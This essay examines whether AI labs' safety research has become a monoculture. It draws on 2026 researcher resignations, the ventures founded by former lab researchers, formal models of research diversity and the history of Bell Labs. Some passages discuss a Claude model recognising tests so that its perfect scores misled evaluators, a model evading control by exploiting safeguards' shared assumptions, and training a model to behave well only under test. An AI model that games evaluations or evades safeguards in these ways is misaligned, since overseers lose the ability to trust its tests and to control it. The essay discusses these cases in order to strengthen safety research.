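Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after about three years there and at OpenAI. His announcement said both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he thought OpenAI's staff had not understood how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

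Coxon called the safety research inadequate under such competitive pressure, though not fake, and thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He left the industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had no financial reason to praise the company or withhold criticism. But he had been at Anthropic for only a few months, and safety research was not his job.

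Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quoted him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, blamed commercial incentives and the belief that other developers would be less careful. He added that more senior employees tended to worry more.

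The official replies were blander. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo. Within days, however, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He also said "We need to slow down" in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Anthropic's head of alignment science has announced that there is no plan, which clearly shows that people there can voice alarm. This is weak evidence against groupthink, because alarm is Anthropic's official position, and an employee who voices it in public is repeating that position in stronger language. Disagreeing with Anthropic would mean disputing what should be done about the danger. paddo points out that Coxon did this by suggesting that the fix might require a temporary ban on improving models, whereas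 Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training or technical progress.

Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei also all expect current methods to lead to superhuman systems fairly soon, and Coxon's fear makes sense only if that forecast is right. His resignation is therefore not evidence that a dissenting safety agenda was being shut out.

Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on Superalignment, then joined Anthropic in 2024 and later left. According to Huxiu's summary of his interview, OpenAI emphasized the enormous benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasized the danger and told a story about irresponsible rivals. The companies had nearly opposite reasons for building stronger AI as fast as they could, so they probably hurried because of something they share, and competition is the obvious candidate.

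Speed can narrow research even when nobody objects to an idea. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier model releases at OpenAI, explained his resignation in The Atlantic in October 2026. He thought that frontier labs should run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. But according to Huxiu, he and his colleagues went straight from one release to the next and hardly had time to consider fundamental changes. A team on that schedule will patch its existing methods because it has no time to try others.

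### A belief that the staff have reason to keep

Shaya Zarkesh, whose departure best fits the worry about shared belief, did not work mainly on safety. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team before quitting in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that a sincere belief in Anthropic's good intentions has distorted the company's judgment. If you think your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and almost any compromise that keeps it ahead can then look like a sacrifice for safety.

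This reasoning depends heavily on a low opinion of the rivals, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that pushing the frontier raises Anthropic's chance of reaching superintelligence first by 20 percentage points, but also adds 1 point to the risk of catastrophe by speeding everyone up. If the risk would be 10 percent with Anthropic in front and 20 percent with a rival in front, pushing ahead removes 0.2 × 10 = 2 points of risk and adds 1, so it is worth doing. If the rival's figure is only 12 percent, pushing ahead removes 0.4 points and adds 1, so Anthropic should hold back. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the decision depends on an estimate that people can easily skew without noticing.

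Anthropic's staff have a motive to judge OpenAI harshly. Zarkesh observes that the more charitable they become about OpenAI, the harder it gets to justify their own acceleration on safety grounds. People who have built their identity around altruism also find it very uncomfortable to think that their work does harm. The bias is harder to see when clever, well-meaning colleagues share it. Zarkesh had doubts while still at the company but recognized the extent of the motivated reasoning only after leaving and talking to hundreds of people outside.

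The letter describes a change in strategy that fits this account. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing toward self-improving AI as desirable. But a company could have made the same changes for good reasons, because the evidence about rivals and about what safety research needs also changed. Zarkesh also gives Anthropic credit for making sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. A company driven only by the need to stay ahead would not have done these things.

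People who give up a famous job need to believe that leaving was right, and people outside the labs may reward harsh criticism as reliably as people inside reward agreement. But Zarkesh's argument doesn't depend on the author being neutral. Zarkesh identifies a particular belief, explains why the people who hold it would resist giving it up, and says it could damage cooperation between labs on slowing down. Anthropic could test the belief by asking outsiders with no stake in the outcome to judge how rivals would behave. Of the people whose departures are covered here, only Zarkesh blames a shared belief for personal errors of judgment, but those errors concerned strategy, not which safety problems to study.

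### What the leavers built

Anthropic is the most successful example of exit. Several of the founders who left OpenAI to start it in 2021 had worked on the research that established the scaling laws, and they continued to bet on scaling at Anthropic. Their departure gave the industry a second large lab with the same expectations about the kind of AI to come, and the rivalry between the two labs gave both a reason to hurry.

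Anthropic's record on safety methods is better. It developed Constitutional AI, made interpretability a major program and pioneered model organisms of misalignment. Some of this might have happened at OpenAI anyway, since Chris Olah worked on interpretability there before he helped found Anthropic. But a small group that had to persuade OpenAI's managers would probably have done less of it. The split therefore widened the range of work on language models, but it was not a test of whether language models were the right thing to work on. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 had a similar but smaller effect. He continued much the same agenda, which helped it survive but added nothing new to the industry.

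Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with two colleagues. The company said it would have one product, a safe superintelligence, and would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stayed ahead. By avoiding ordinary products, it tried to escape the commercial pressure that had hurt Superalignment. Sutskever said in late 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research and that his company was pursuing a different technical approach. He may well have opened a new agenda, but through 2025 the company had published almost nothing about how its safety methods would work, so outsiders could not check whether he had. This secrecy also keeps other labs from borrowing from the approach or finding its mistakes.

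LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, has a clearer claim to novelty. Most labs are building agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. Bengio wants to build what he calls Scientist AI, which would try to explain the world and answer questions with honest probabilities, but would have no goals of its own. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, so that the system could block the action if the chance were too high. The main difficulty is that someone could turn an excellent predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would bring about a given result and then carrying it out. LawZero drops the assumption that powerful AI must be an agent, but it still relies on deep learning and so assumes that powerful AI will be a neural network.

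Bengio had spent his career mainly at a university, so one of the clearest new safety agendas among these ventures did not come from a researcher leaving a frontier lab. This suggests that protecting researchers outside the labs may do at least as much for intellectual variety as encouraging dissenters to leave them.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has made the largest break with language models. It builds *world models*, which learn to predict how a situation will change. LeCun has proposed that such a system plan by searching for actions that achieve its objective without violating built-in guardrails. He thinks this would make it controllable by design, because it could do only what its objectives and guardrails allowed. The researcher Steven Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun had not explained how to write objectives that stay safe when a very capable planner pursues them. A guardrail against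 harming people is useful only if the system identifies harm as we would in situations its designers never considered. LeCun also regards fears of AI takeover as badly exaggerated, so his company may test a new kind of AI without putting much work into studying how it could go wrong.

| Venture | Founders came from | Main break with the scaling bet | New safety agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | OpenAI | None | New methods for language models |
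| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Mainly OpenAI | Claimed, few details | Unclear |
| LawZero (2025) | A university | AI without goals of its own | Yes |
| AMI Labs (2026) | Meta | World models in place of language models | Possibly, through built-in guardrails |

The funding for these ventures is less encouraging. LawZero, whose purpose is most plainly a new safety agenda, launched with about $30 million from donors. Safe Superintelligence had raised roughly $3 billion by April 2025, and AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026. On these figures, LawZero had less than 1 percent of the three organizations' combined funding.

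Other researchers who left have worked on checking the labs. Huxiu reported that Brundage founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, because he does not want the companies to assess themselves. Cunningham joined METR and helped write its analysis of OpenAI's pretraining losses. He could publish it without OpenAI's permission, which is a real gain. But audits and measurements mostly show whether a lab is doing what it says it does, so somebody else would still have to develop a different way of making AI safe.

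### Who the record leaves out

Resignation letters come from a small and unusual group, because people who are content with their lab's research rarely publish essays saying so, and others leave quietly for more money. Even a public letter may reveal little about why its writer left. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter about a world "in peril". In *Doom and Gloom*, Landymore found the letter painfully short of specifics, and it would be a mistake to attribute the resignation to any particular cause.

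Legal agreements and financial incentives both discourage departing researchers from speaking publicly. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company tied his vested equity to a promise not to disparage it. He refused to sign and eventually kept the equity, but he could not have known he would. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported on it. Confidentiality agreements can still prevent researchers from describing a rejected project in enough detail for anyone to judge whether the rejection was reasonable. Employees whose shares will soon be worth a lot of money also have a reason to wait before resigning publicly, so the number of public resignations may depend on vesting schedules rather than the state of the research.

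It is even harder to observe employees speaking up inside a lab. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. Far more people signed than have ever resigned in protest, and anyone who looked only at resignations would have missed them. Coxon himself asked researchers who stay to consider whether to "take this moment to call for different conditions" (Fortune, 2026).

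Retention figures would help, but the available ones are crude. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. It used career data rather than company records, and it did not separate safety researchers from other staff. High retention is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic might keep its people because it listens to them, because it hired only those who already agreed, or because they think leaving would make the world more dangerous.

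The best figure for safety staff comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one critic's count, and some of those people may have moved to other teams. A loss of nearly half within months would be much faster than the third of all hires that SignalFire estimated OpenAI lost over two years, but the two figures measure different things.

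A sound comparison would follow everyone a lab hired for research in a given year, recording which assumptions they worked from when they arrived, whether they left, and what they studied afterward. Suppose 40 percent of those who doubted the scaling forecast left within two years, compared with 20 percent of those who accepted it, and pay and seniority did not explain the gap. That would be good evidence that researchers' beliefs affected whether they left. The leavers' later papers would show whether they were pursuing their doubts elsewhere in the industry. If the two groups left at the same rate, the lab's uniformity would have to come from hiring or people changing their minds after they arrived.

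## When a variety of approaches reduces risk

A lab becomes more uniform when its doubters leave, but its AI doesn't necessarily become less safe. If the people who stay are working on the best idea available, moving some of them to worse ideas could do harm. Philosophers and economists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly with small mathematical models. In these models, variety works better under some conditions and concentration under others, and it is hard to tell which conditions apply to AI safety.

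### Ten teams and two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray photographs are more promising than guesswork and model building, so they all use X-rays. Only model building could have revealed the structure, so they never find it. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the community would have done better if a few had taken the less promising route.

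Kitcher gave each method a curve that relates effort to results. One version is

chance of success = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where n is the number of people or teams working on the method, p is the ceiling that the chance approaches as more of them join, and k measures how quickly effort pays off. Suppose a lab has ten teams and two ways of making a model safe. The better method succeeds with chance 0.6(1 − e^(−0.3n)) and the other with chance 0.3(1 − e^(−0.3n)).

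With all ten teams on the better method, the lab has a 57 percent chance of success. If it moves three teams to the other method, the two chances are about 53 and 18 percent. As long as the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.527)(1 − 0.178) ≈ 0.61

The split helps because of diminishing returns. The tenth team on the better method adds only one percentage point, while the first team on the other method has an almost 8 percent chance of success. But the gain is modest, and a lab can easily put too many teams on the weaker method. An even split gives 59 percent, and putting six teams on the weaker method gives slightly less than not splitting at all.

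The gain also depends on how the two methods' failures are correlated. In the table, only this correlation changes, and each method's chance of success is the same as before.

| How the methods are related | All ten on the better one | Seven and three |
|---|---|---|
| At most one of them can work | 57% | 70% |
| They succeed or fail independently | 57% | 61% |
| Both need a premise that has a 70% chance of being true | 57% | 57% |
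| The weaker one succeeds only when the better one does | 57% | 53% |

Kitcher assumed for simplicity that at most one method can work, which is the most favorable case for variety. Safety agendas that all assume future AI will be a scaled-up language model are closer to the case of a common premise, where the seven-three split gains nothing. (Moving only two teams would still gain half a point.)

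The result can be the same when a method needs a minimum number of teams. If the weaker method achieves nothing with fewer than five teams, the three teams on it are wasted and the lab's chance falls to 53 percent. An even split would still beat concentration, but no split would if the method needed six teams. Kitcher also studied an S-shaped curve, on which progress is slow until a critical mass of people is working on a method. If a single method needs the entire workforce to reach its ceiling, everyone should work on the better one.

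Researchers can pursue different approaches even when they agree on which is most likely to succeed. One may think a colleague's approach is more promising but work on another because the colleague's is already well staffed. A lab whose staff all accept the scaling forecast could therefore have a varied research program if its managers planned for the forecast being wrong.

Kitcher suggests that ambition could produce a good split without a planner. Suppose that a successful method wins a prize and each team using it is equally likely to collect it. If all ten teams use the better method, each has a 5.7 percent chance of winning. A team that switched to the other method, which no one is using, would have a 7.8 percent chance, so one switches. The teams stop switching when eight use the better method and two use the other, which gives the community a 61 percent chance of success, almost as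 good as the best split.

That mechanism is probably weak inside an AI lab, where managers allocate compute and a researcher can't simply switch to another approach. It also fails when a method needs a critical mass of researchers, because one person who switches to it achieves nothing alone. Kitcher's remedy was a powerful lab director who can move a whole group at once. This supports letting research leads choose their own direction, though that helps only if some of them want to try a new approach.

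### When researchers share results too quickly

A community that starts out divided can still lose its variety too soon. Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), gives the example of four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. The two optimists try the new treatment, and the other two stay with the old one.

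Suppose the new treatment is better, but both optimists get mildly discouraging results. With Zollman's numbers, this happens 16 percent of the time. Once all four researchers have heard both results, even the most hopeful puts the chance that the new treatment is better at only 46 percent. Nobody tries it again, and because work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, nobody discovers the mistake. If the most hopeful researcher had not heard the other optimist's result, she would still have put the chance at 56 percent and would have run another trial.

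Zollman then simulated larger groups. When each researcher heard only from two neighbors, the group found the better treatment more often than when everyone heard from everyone, but it took much longer. March's model of organizational learning has a similar trade-off between fast agreement and accurate beliefs. In a 2010 version, Zollman found that stubborn researchers could protect a group just as limited communication did. Combining the two hurt the group, because stubborn people who hear little evidence may never agree. A research community therefore needs disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends.

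*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reruns Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and finds that the benefit of limited communication mostly disappears. Zollman had compared treatments that worked 50 and 50.1 percent of the time. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, limited communication improved the success rate by less than two points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and not at all when it worked 52.5 percent of the time. In one setting with 100 researchers, full communication led to the right answer 99 percent of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. Limited communication always led to the right answer but took 1,977 rounds.

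So limited communication helps only when there are few researchers, each gathers little data, and the options are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that when researchers have too little data, it is odd to respond by hiding some of it from them. They prefer that everyone share results while some people keep testing the option that looks worse.

The best-known historical example of harm from too much communication is also in doubt. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, and philosophers have blamed his influential study for delaying the discovery that bacteria cause most ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the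 bacterial hypothesis. They suspect that other historical examples will be hard to find.

Some questions in AI safety have the features that make early agreement risky. Only a few groups study any one technique, large experiments are expensive, and rival techniques can perform about equally well. One team's disappointing results, such as Google DeepMind's with sparse autoencoders, could lead every other team to drop a tool. It would be better for labs to share such results and for one or two groups to keep working on the tool with full knowledge of them. The models offer less guidance on questions about systems that don't exist yet, because they assume that somebody can run the trial.

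### Does diversity beat ability?

People who want varied teams often cite a much bolder claim, that a randomly chosen team can do better than a team of the best individual performers. Lu Hong and Scott Page supported this claim with a simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

The simulation has 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value, and the task is to find the highest. A problem solver is an ordered list of three different numbers from 1 to 20. It checks the points that many steps ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to one. There are 6,840 possible solvers. When each solver started where the last got stuck, ten random solvers beat the ten that did best alone. Hong and Page attributed the result to the best solvers being similar to one another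 and so getting stuck in the same places.

The theorem says that under certain conditions a large enough random group is sure to beat a group of the best. Page later wrote that this was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem is close to trivial once its assumptions are clear:

1. Every solver gets stuck somewhere short of the best answer.
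2. Wherever one solver gets stuck, another can make progress.
3. There is a single best solver.
4. Several copies of a solver do no better than one copy.

It follows directly from these that all the solvers together always find the answer and that any number of copies of the best one sometimes don't. Thompson illustrates the proof with a die whose faces stand for six solvers. Rolling it 50 times picks a random group that will almost certainly include all six. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the 50 best solvers from that pool will almost certainly give 50 copies of the same one. The random group does better because it contains all six solvers, including the best one. A company can't hire copies of the same applicant, so the theorem has no bearing on whom it should hire.

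Thompson also found that the published theorem omits a necessary condition, that no two points have the same value. When she reran the simulation, teams picked for maximum diversity did worse than the median random team. If diversity had caused the random teams' success, more diversity should have helped.

Her criticism means the theorem can't support an argument for diversity in the real world, but it doesn't show that diversity is useless. Later work is divided. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions to allow what it considers a fair comparison, and proves that ability then beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the simulations and concludes that diversity may sometimes win, but that these models can't reliably predict when. Experiments with people are also inconclusive. In *When Does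 Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diverse groups were better at guessing the number of marbles in a jar, but the same people did not show this advantage on an abstract statistical problem.

In *Making the Difference*, Page usefully distinguishes the gains from pursuing several approaches in case some fail, which Kitcher studied, from the gains from combining different tools on one problem. AI safety has a good example of the second kind. Anthropic needed both evaluations and interpretability to discover that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect test results depended partly on recognizing the tests. But both agendas study large language models, so a lab can get this benefit while relying on a single assumption about what future AI will be.

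### Running projects in parallel

Kitcher's community has a fixed number of workers, but an organization that can spend more can start several projects and drop most of them later. The economist Richard Nelson analyzed this strategy for the US Air Force. His paper *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) recommends it when the technical advance sought is large, when nobody knows which design is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

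*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts and extends an example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. The Air Force wants a new fighter plane. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 percent chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs $100 million and 50 months. The last column adds $1 million for each month of waiting.

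| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from completing a poor design. Scherer added an option that Nelson left out, trying prototypes one after another, which is cheapest if delay doesn't matter. When delay is expensive, building three at once is best. In a wider analysis, Scherer found that funding more approaches is worthwhile when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to work. The famous example is the wartime atomic bomb project, which developed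 two bomb designs side by side.

These results seem to support variety in AI safety, where success would be extremely valuable and no approach is very likely to work. But prototypes may be less informative in AI safety than in Nelson's example, where a 20-month test reliably shows whether a design is good. A safety method that does well on today's model may fail on a much more capable one, so an early test could lead a lab to drop the wrong project. Prototypes also vary widely in price. A team can test a new way of monitoring an existing model quite cheaply, but a serious trial of a different kind of AI could cost far more, because someone has to build the AI first.

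### Three safeguards with one assumption

A lab with several research projects may need only one of them to succeed. Once it has a model in use, the risk is that all its safeguards fail at the same time. Suppose there are three safeguards, and each fails in 10 percent of dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one in a thousand of those situations (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

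Now suppose the lab developed all three by watching how the model behaves in tests. They all depend on the model behaving the same way in real use, and there is a 5 percent chance that it doesn't, in which case all three fail. The chance of joint failure is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051

or 5.1 percent, about fifty times as high. Nearly all of this risk comes from the shared assumption, and more of the same kind of work barely reduces it. A fourth safeguard that also fails 10 percent of the time and depends on the same assumption would lower the figure only to 5.0 percent.

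A much less reliable safeguard would help more if it didn't depend on the assumption. Suppose the lab replaces one of the three with strict limits on what the model can access, and these limits fail 40 percent of the time regardless of how the model behaves in tests. The chance that all three safeguards fail together drops to 2.4 percent. A manager who compared the safeguards one at a time would have rejected the replacement because it fails four times as often.

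The lab would also get no warning from its own record. As long as the assumption holds, all three safeguards will fail together in one test out of a thousand, and the lab will have good data to support its confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was misleading in this way.

We can use these numbers to calculate how much narrow research reduces safety. Suppose that developing the different safeguard takes time away from the other two, so each of those two now fails 15 percent of the time instead of 10. Suppose also that serious harm follows whenever all three fail.

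| | Assumption has a 5% chance of being false | Assumption has a 0.5% chance of being false |
|---|---|---|
| Three similar safeguards | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Two similar safeguards and one different | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Safety cost of the similar set | 2.2 points | −0.5 points |

If the assumption has a 5 percent chance of being false, relying on similar safeguards adds 2.2 points of risk compared with relying on varied ones. If the chance is 0.5 percent, similar safeguards are safer. The two strategies are equally risky at about 1.3 percent. Probably no one can estimate the chance that a basic assumption about AI is false precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below 1.3 percent, and people who all share the assumption are especially likely to underestimate it.

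The calculation leaves out delay, which also reduces safety. If a danger appears a year before the lab has a safeguard against it, that safeguard in effect fails every time that year. The calculation also assumes that failures happen by chance. An attacker, or a model trying to evade control, would look for an assumption whose failure would defeat every safeguard, so a shared weakness could be more dangerous than its probability suggests.

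### The case for concentration

Short deadlines are a strong reason to concentrate on the better method. If the ten teams had so little time that k fell from 0.3 to 0.05, putting them all on that method would give a 24 percent chance of success. Moving even one team would lower it to 23 percent, because the better method would not reach the point of diminishing returns in that time.

Kitcher reached a similar conclusion about rival theories. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that each of two theories is true, with q₁ the larger and the two adding up to 1. Let u₁ be the value of having had everyone work on the true theory, and suppose that everyone working on the false one does equal damage. Let u₂ be the smaller value of having divided the work and settled the question, and p the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it. Dividing the work is better if

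p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose p is one half and u₂ is half of u₁. The community should divide at odds of 60 to 40, because the difference of 0.2 is less than 0.25, but not at 70 to 30, where the difference is 0.4. Even a moderate lead can justify concentrating on one approach when immediate progress is worth much more than settling the question later.

This seems to contradict Nelson's fighter plane example, where urgency was a reason to run more projects. But the Air Force could buy extra prototypes, while Kitcher's scientists had to leave one project to join another. AI labs have a lot of money but are short of computation and experienced safety researchers. For work that needs large models, a lab is probably closer to Kitcher's situation. For work that needs little of either resource, it is closer to Nelson's, and a tight deadline is then a poor reason to pursue only one approach.

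The expense of working on frontier models is another reason to concentrate research on fewer agendas. If a lab can afford only one large training experiment a year for safety, splitting the budget evenly between two agendas might leave neither with enough to run one. Two half-funded programs could make a list of projects look varied yet produce no results that the leadership could act on.

Ideas also differ in quality. If the weaker method in the original example could never have more than a 5 percent chance of success, instead of 30, moving one team to it would lower the lab's chance from 57.0 to 56.5 percent. Plenty of proposals for making AI safe are probably no better than this, and a lab that funded them all would waste effort it needs. In Kitcher's model, however, everyone knows each method's chances. In a lab, the people who judge an unfamiliar idea hopeless have usually spent their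 careers on the familiar one. They may well be right, but their agreement is weak evidence if it all comes from the same assumption.

Variety can also last too long. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the factors that keep scientists divided can also stop them from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. Reviewing this research in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) adds that some of these factors tend to split a community into hostile camps. A lab that needs to install a proven safeguard next month can't wait until every researcher is convinced.

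Another argument is that the world is safer if the labs resemble one another. Suppose each design for advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of being so dangerous that a single lab using it would cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then 10 percent if four labs use the same design, but 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, if they use four designs with unrelated dangers. When labs are similar, interpretability researchers can also apply what they learn from one kind of network almost everywhere, and a government inspector needs to understand only one kind of system.

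This is a good argument against developing many kinds of powerful AI at once. But most of the case for variety is about how labs study and defend their systems, not which systems they build. Four labs could build similar models and protect them with safeguards that rest on different assumptions. They would then benefit from common research without all being exposed to the same hidden flaw.

The two kinds of variety are harder to separate for agendas such as safety by design, which need a new kind of AI. But a small research prototype is much less dangerous than a commercial product, and the aim is to find a design with less than a 10 percent chance of disaster. If someone found one with a 2 percent chance, the same argument would favor every lab switching to it. The labs could only learn that such a design existed if someone had worked on an alternative.

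The argument also depends on the kind of harm. The expected number of labs with a dangerous design is 0.4 in both cases, and similarity only determines whether dangerous designs occur together or separately. It is better for them to occur together if the harm is an irreversible catastrophe that one lab can cause alone. With a lesser failure, such as a flaw that lets criminals take control of models, separate occurrence is better because unaffected labs can keep working and help contain the damage.

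### Which conditions hold for AI safety

| Variety helps if | Does this hold for AI safety? |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows which approach is best | Yes, for systems much more capable than today's |
| The leading approach has diminishing returns | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |
| Approaches fail for different reasons | Often not, when they all assume that future AI will resemble current models |
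| Each approach can get enough effort to work | Yes for cheap research on existing models, doubtful for new kinds of AI |
| Early tests can tell good approaches from bad | Partly, and mainly for current models |
| Labs would adopt an alternative that worked | Yes for AI control, unknown for agendas that would replace language models |

The best-supported reason to pursue a variety of approaches is uncertainty about which will work. Even Anthropic's head of alignment science says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. When experts are this unsure, a large bet on one approach needs another justification, such as a deadline or a high minimum cost.

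Diminishing returns are harder to judge. Human feedback was the largest category in the 2024 count of lab papers, so it is a natural place to look for them, but a crowded topic can still be productive. A lab could compare the results of its last few projects on human feedback with those of its first few on a less popular topic.

The most important factor is probably whether the approaches fail for different reasons, because a lab can run many programs that share a weakness and get very little protection from them. Labs can partly measure this. If two safeguards each miss 10 percent of the same set of attacks and their failures are independent, about 1 percent of the attacks should get past both. If 6 percent do, the safeguards share a weakness. This test finds only weaknesses that current models and known attacks expose. To find others, a lab could train a model to violate one of the lab's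 assumptions, for example by behaving well only when it detects a test, and check which safeguards still work.

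## What Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and Los Alamos show

The models of divided research leave out the manager who can refuse to pay for the second approach. Three laboratories had such managers, and their histories can be used to test the claim that an organization's central bet determines which problems its researchers may pursue. Bell Labs belonged to a telephone monopoly, Xerox PARC to a copier company, and wartime Los Alamos to an army that needed results quickly. In all three, researchers were able to start work that didn't fit the bet. Most of their trouble came later, when they needed money for the work or when somebody wanted to use the result.

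### How telephone bills paid for research

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century and bet on a single national network. Its research arm, Bell Labs, opened in 1925 and employed roughly 25,000 people before the government broke up AT&T in the 1980s, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985).

A monopoly can afford research that a smaller competitor can't. Suppose an invention costs $30 million to develop and saves one dollar per telephone per year. A company with 10 million telephones gets its money back in three years, but a company with 1 million needs thirty. Regulators also let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs, including research. The MetaFilter post *The very knowledge that it was possible to record a conversation* (2010) quotes a writer who called the higher prices in effect a tax on Americans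 that funded basic research.

The money gave researchers a great deal of freedom. *True Innovation at Bell Labs* (Blackman, 2012) reproduces a newspaper feature that describes staff making small improvements to the network while also thinking about the most revolutionary inventions they could imagine. The transistor, which Bell Labs researchers invented in 1947, is the famous result. Some of the work had little to do with telephones. Around 1969, several years before anyone at Xerox had a painting program, Joan Miller wrote a crude one at Bell Labs for an eight-color display, and it was no threat to anything AT&T sold.

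### Clarence Hickman's recorder

In the 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that recorded telephone messages on magnetic tape. Soon after he demonstrated it, AT&T ordered the labs to stop all research on magnetic storage, according to Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*. Managers feared that the technology would "greatly restrict the use of the telephone" if people knew their conversations could be recorded.

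The historian Mark Clark came across Hickman's notebook in the Bell archives. He wrote in *Suppressing Innovation* (1993) that upper management at Bell Labs and AT&T had hidden the engineers' technical successes.

The managers' reasoning made sense, even though their fear may have been silly. Suppose, using invented figures, that answering machines would have earned AT&T $10 million a year but caused nervous customers to make 2 percent fewer calls. On telephone revenue of $1 billion, AT&T would have lost $20 million to gain $10 million. A newcomer with no telephone business would have gained the $10 million without the loss. The same invention can therefore be a good investment for an outsider and a bad one for the company whose employee made it.

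AT&T suppressed the machine even though nobody there seems to have doubted that it worked, so this was not an intellectual monoculture in the usual sense. The company had already opposed phonograph-based answering machines in the 1920s, and only large firms with private telephone systems could use them. Employing managers with more varied opinions about magnetism would not have helped. An AI lab is in a similar position when a safety project might show that customers should use its main product less, because its leaders could find the proposal entirely convincing and still prefer not to know the answer.

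The popular version of the story overstates the damage. The "60 years" in Gizmodo's title is roughly how long it took the public to learn about the order, as the MetaFilter post points out, not how long Americans went without the technology. Magnetic tape reached the United States through foreign technology, mainly German, and answering machines using magnetic recording went on sale there in 1953. AT&T also wasn't the only obstacle. In a conference paper on American audio engineering, Clark (1993) blamed broader social and economic factors for the slow growth of magnetic recording. Still, the core of the case is based on the company's own archives, so it is better supported than most stories about ideas that big companies ignored.

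### AT&T and packet switching

Paul Baran worked outside AT&T, as an engineer at RAND, a research organization that advised the US military. In 1959 he was worried that a Soviet missile strike could destroy the country's communications. A telephone call then held a path open between two telephones until the call ended. Baran proposed cutting each message into pieces, sending them by different routes and reassembling them at the other end, so that a damaged network could still deliver it. Engineers now call this *packet switching*, and the internet depends on it.

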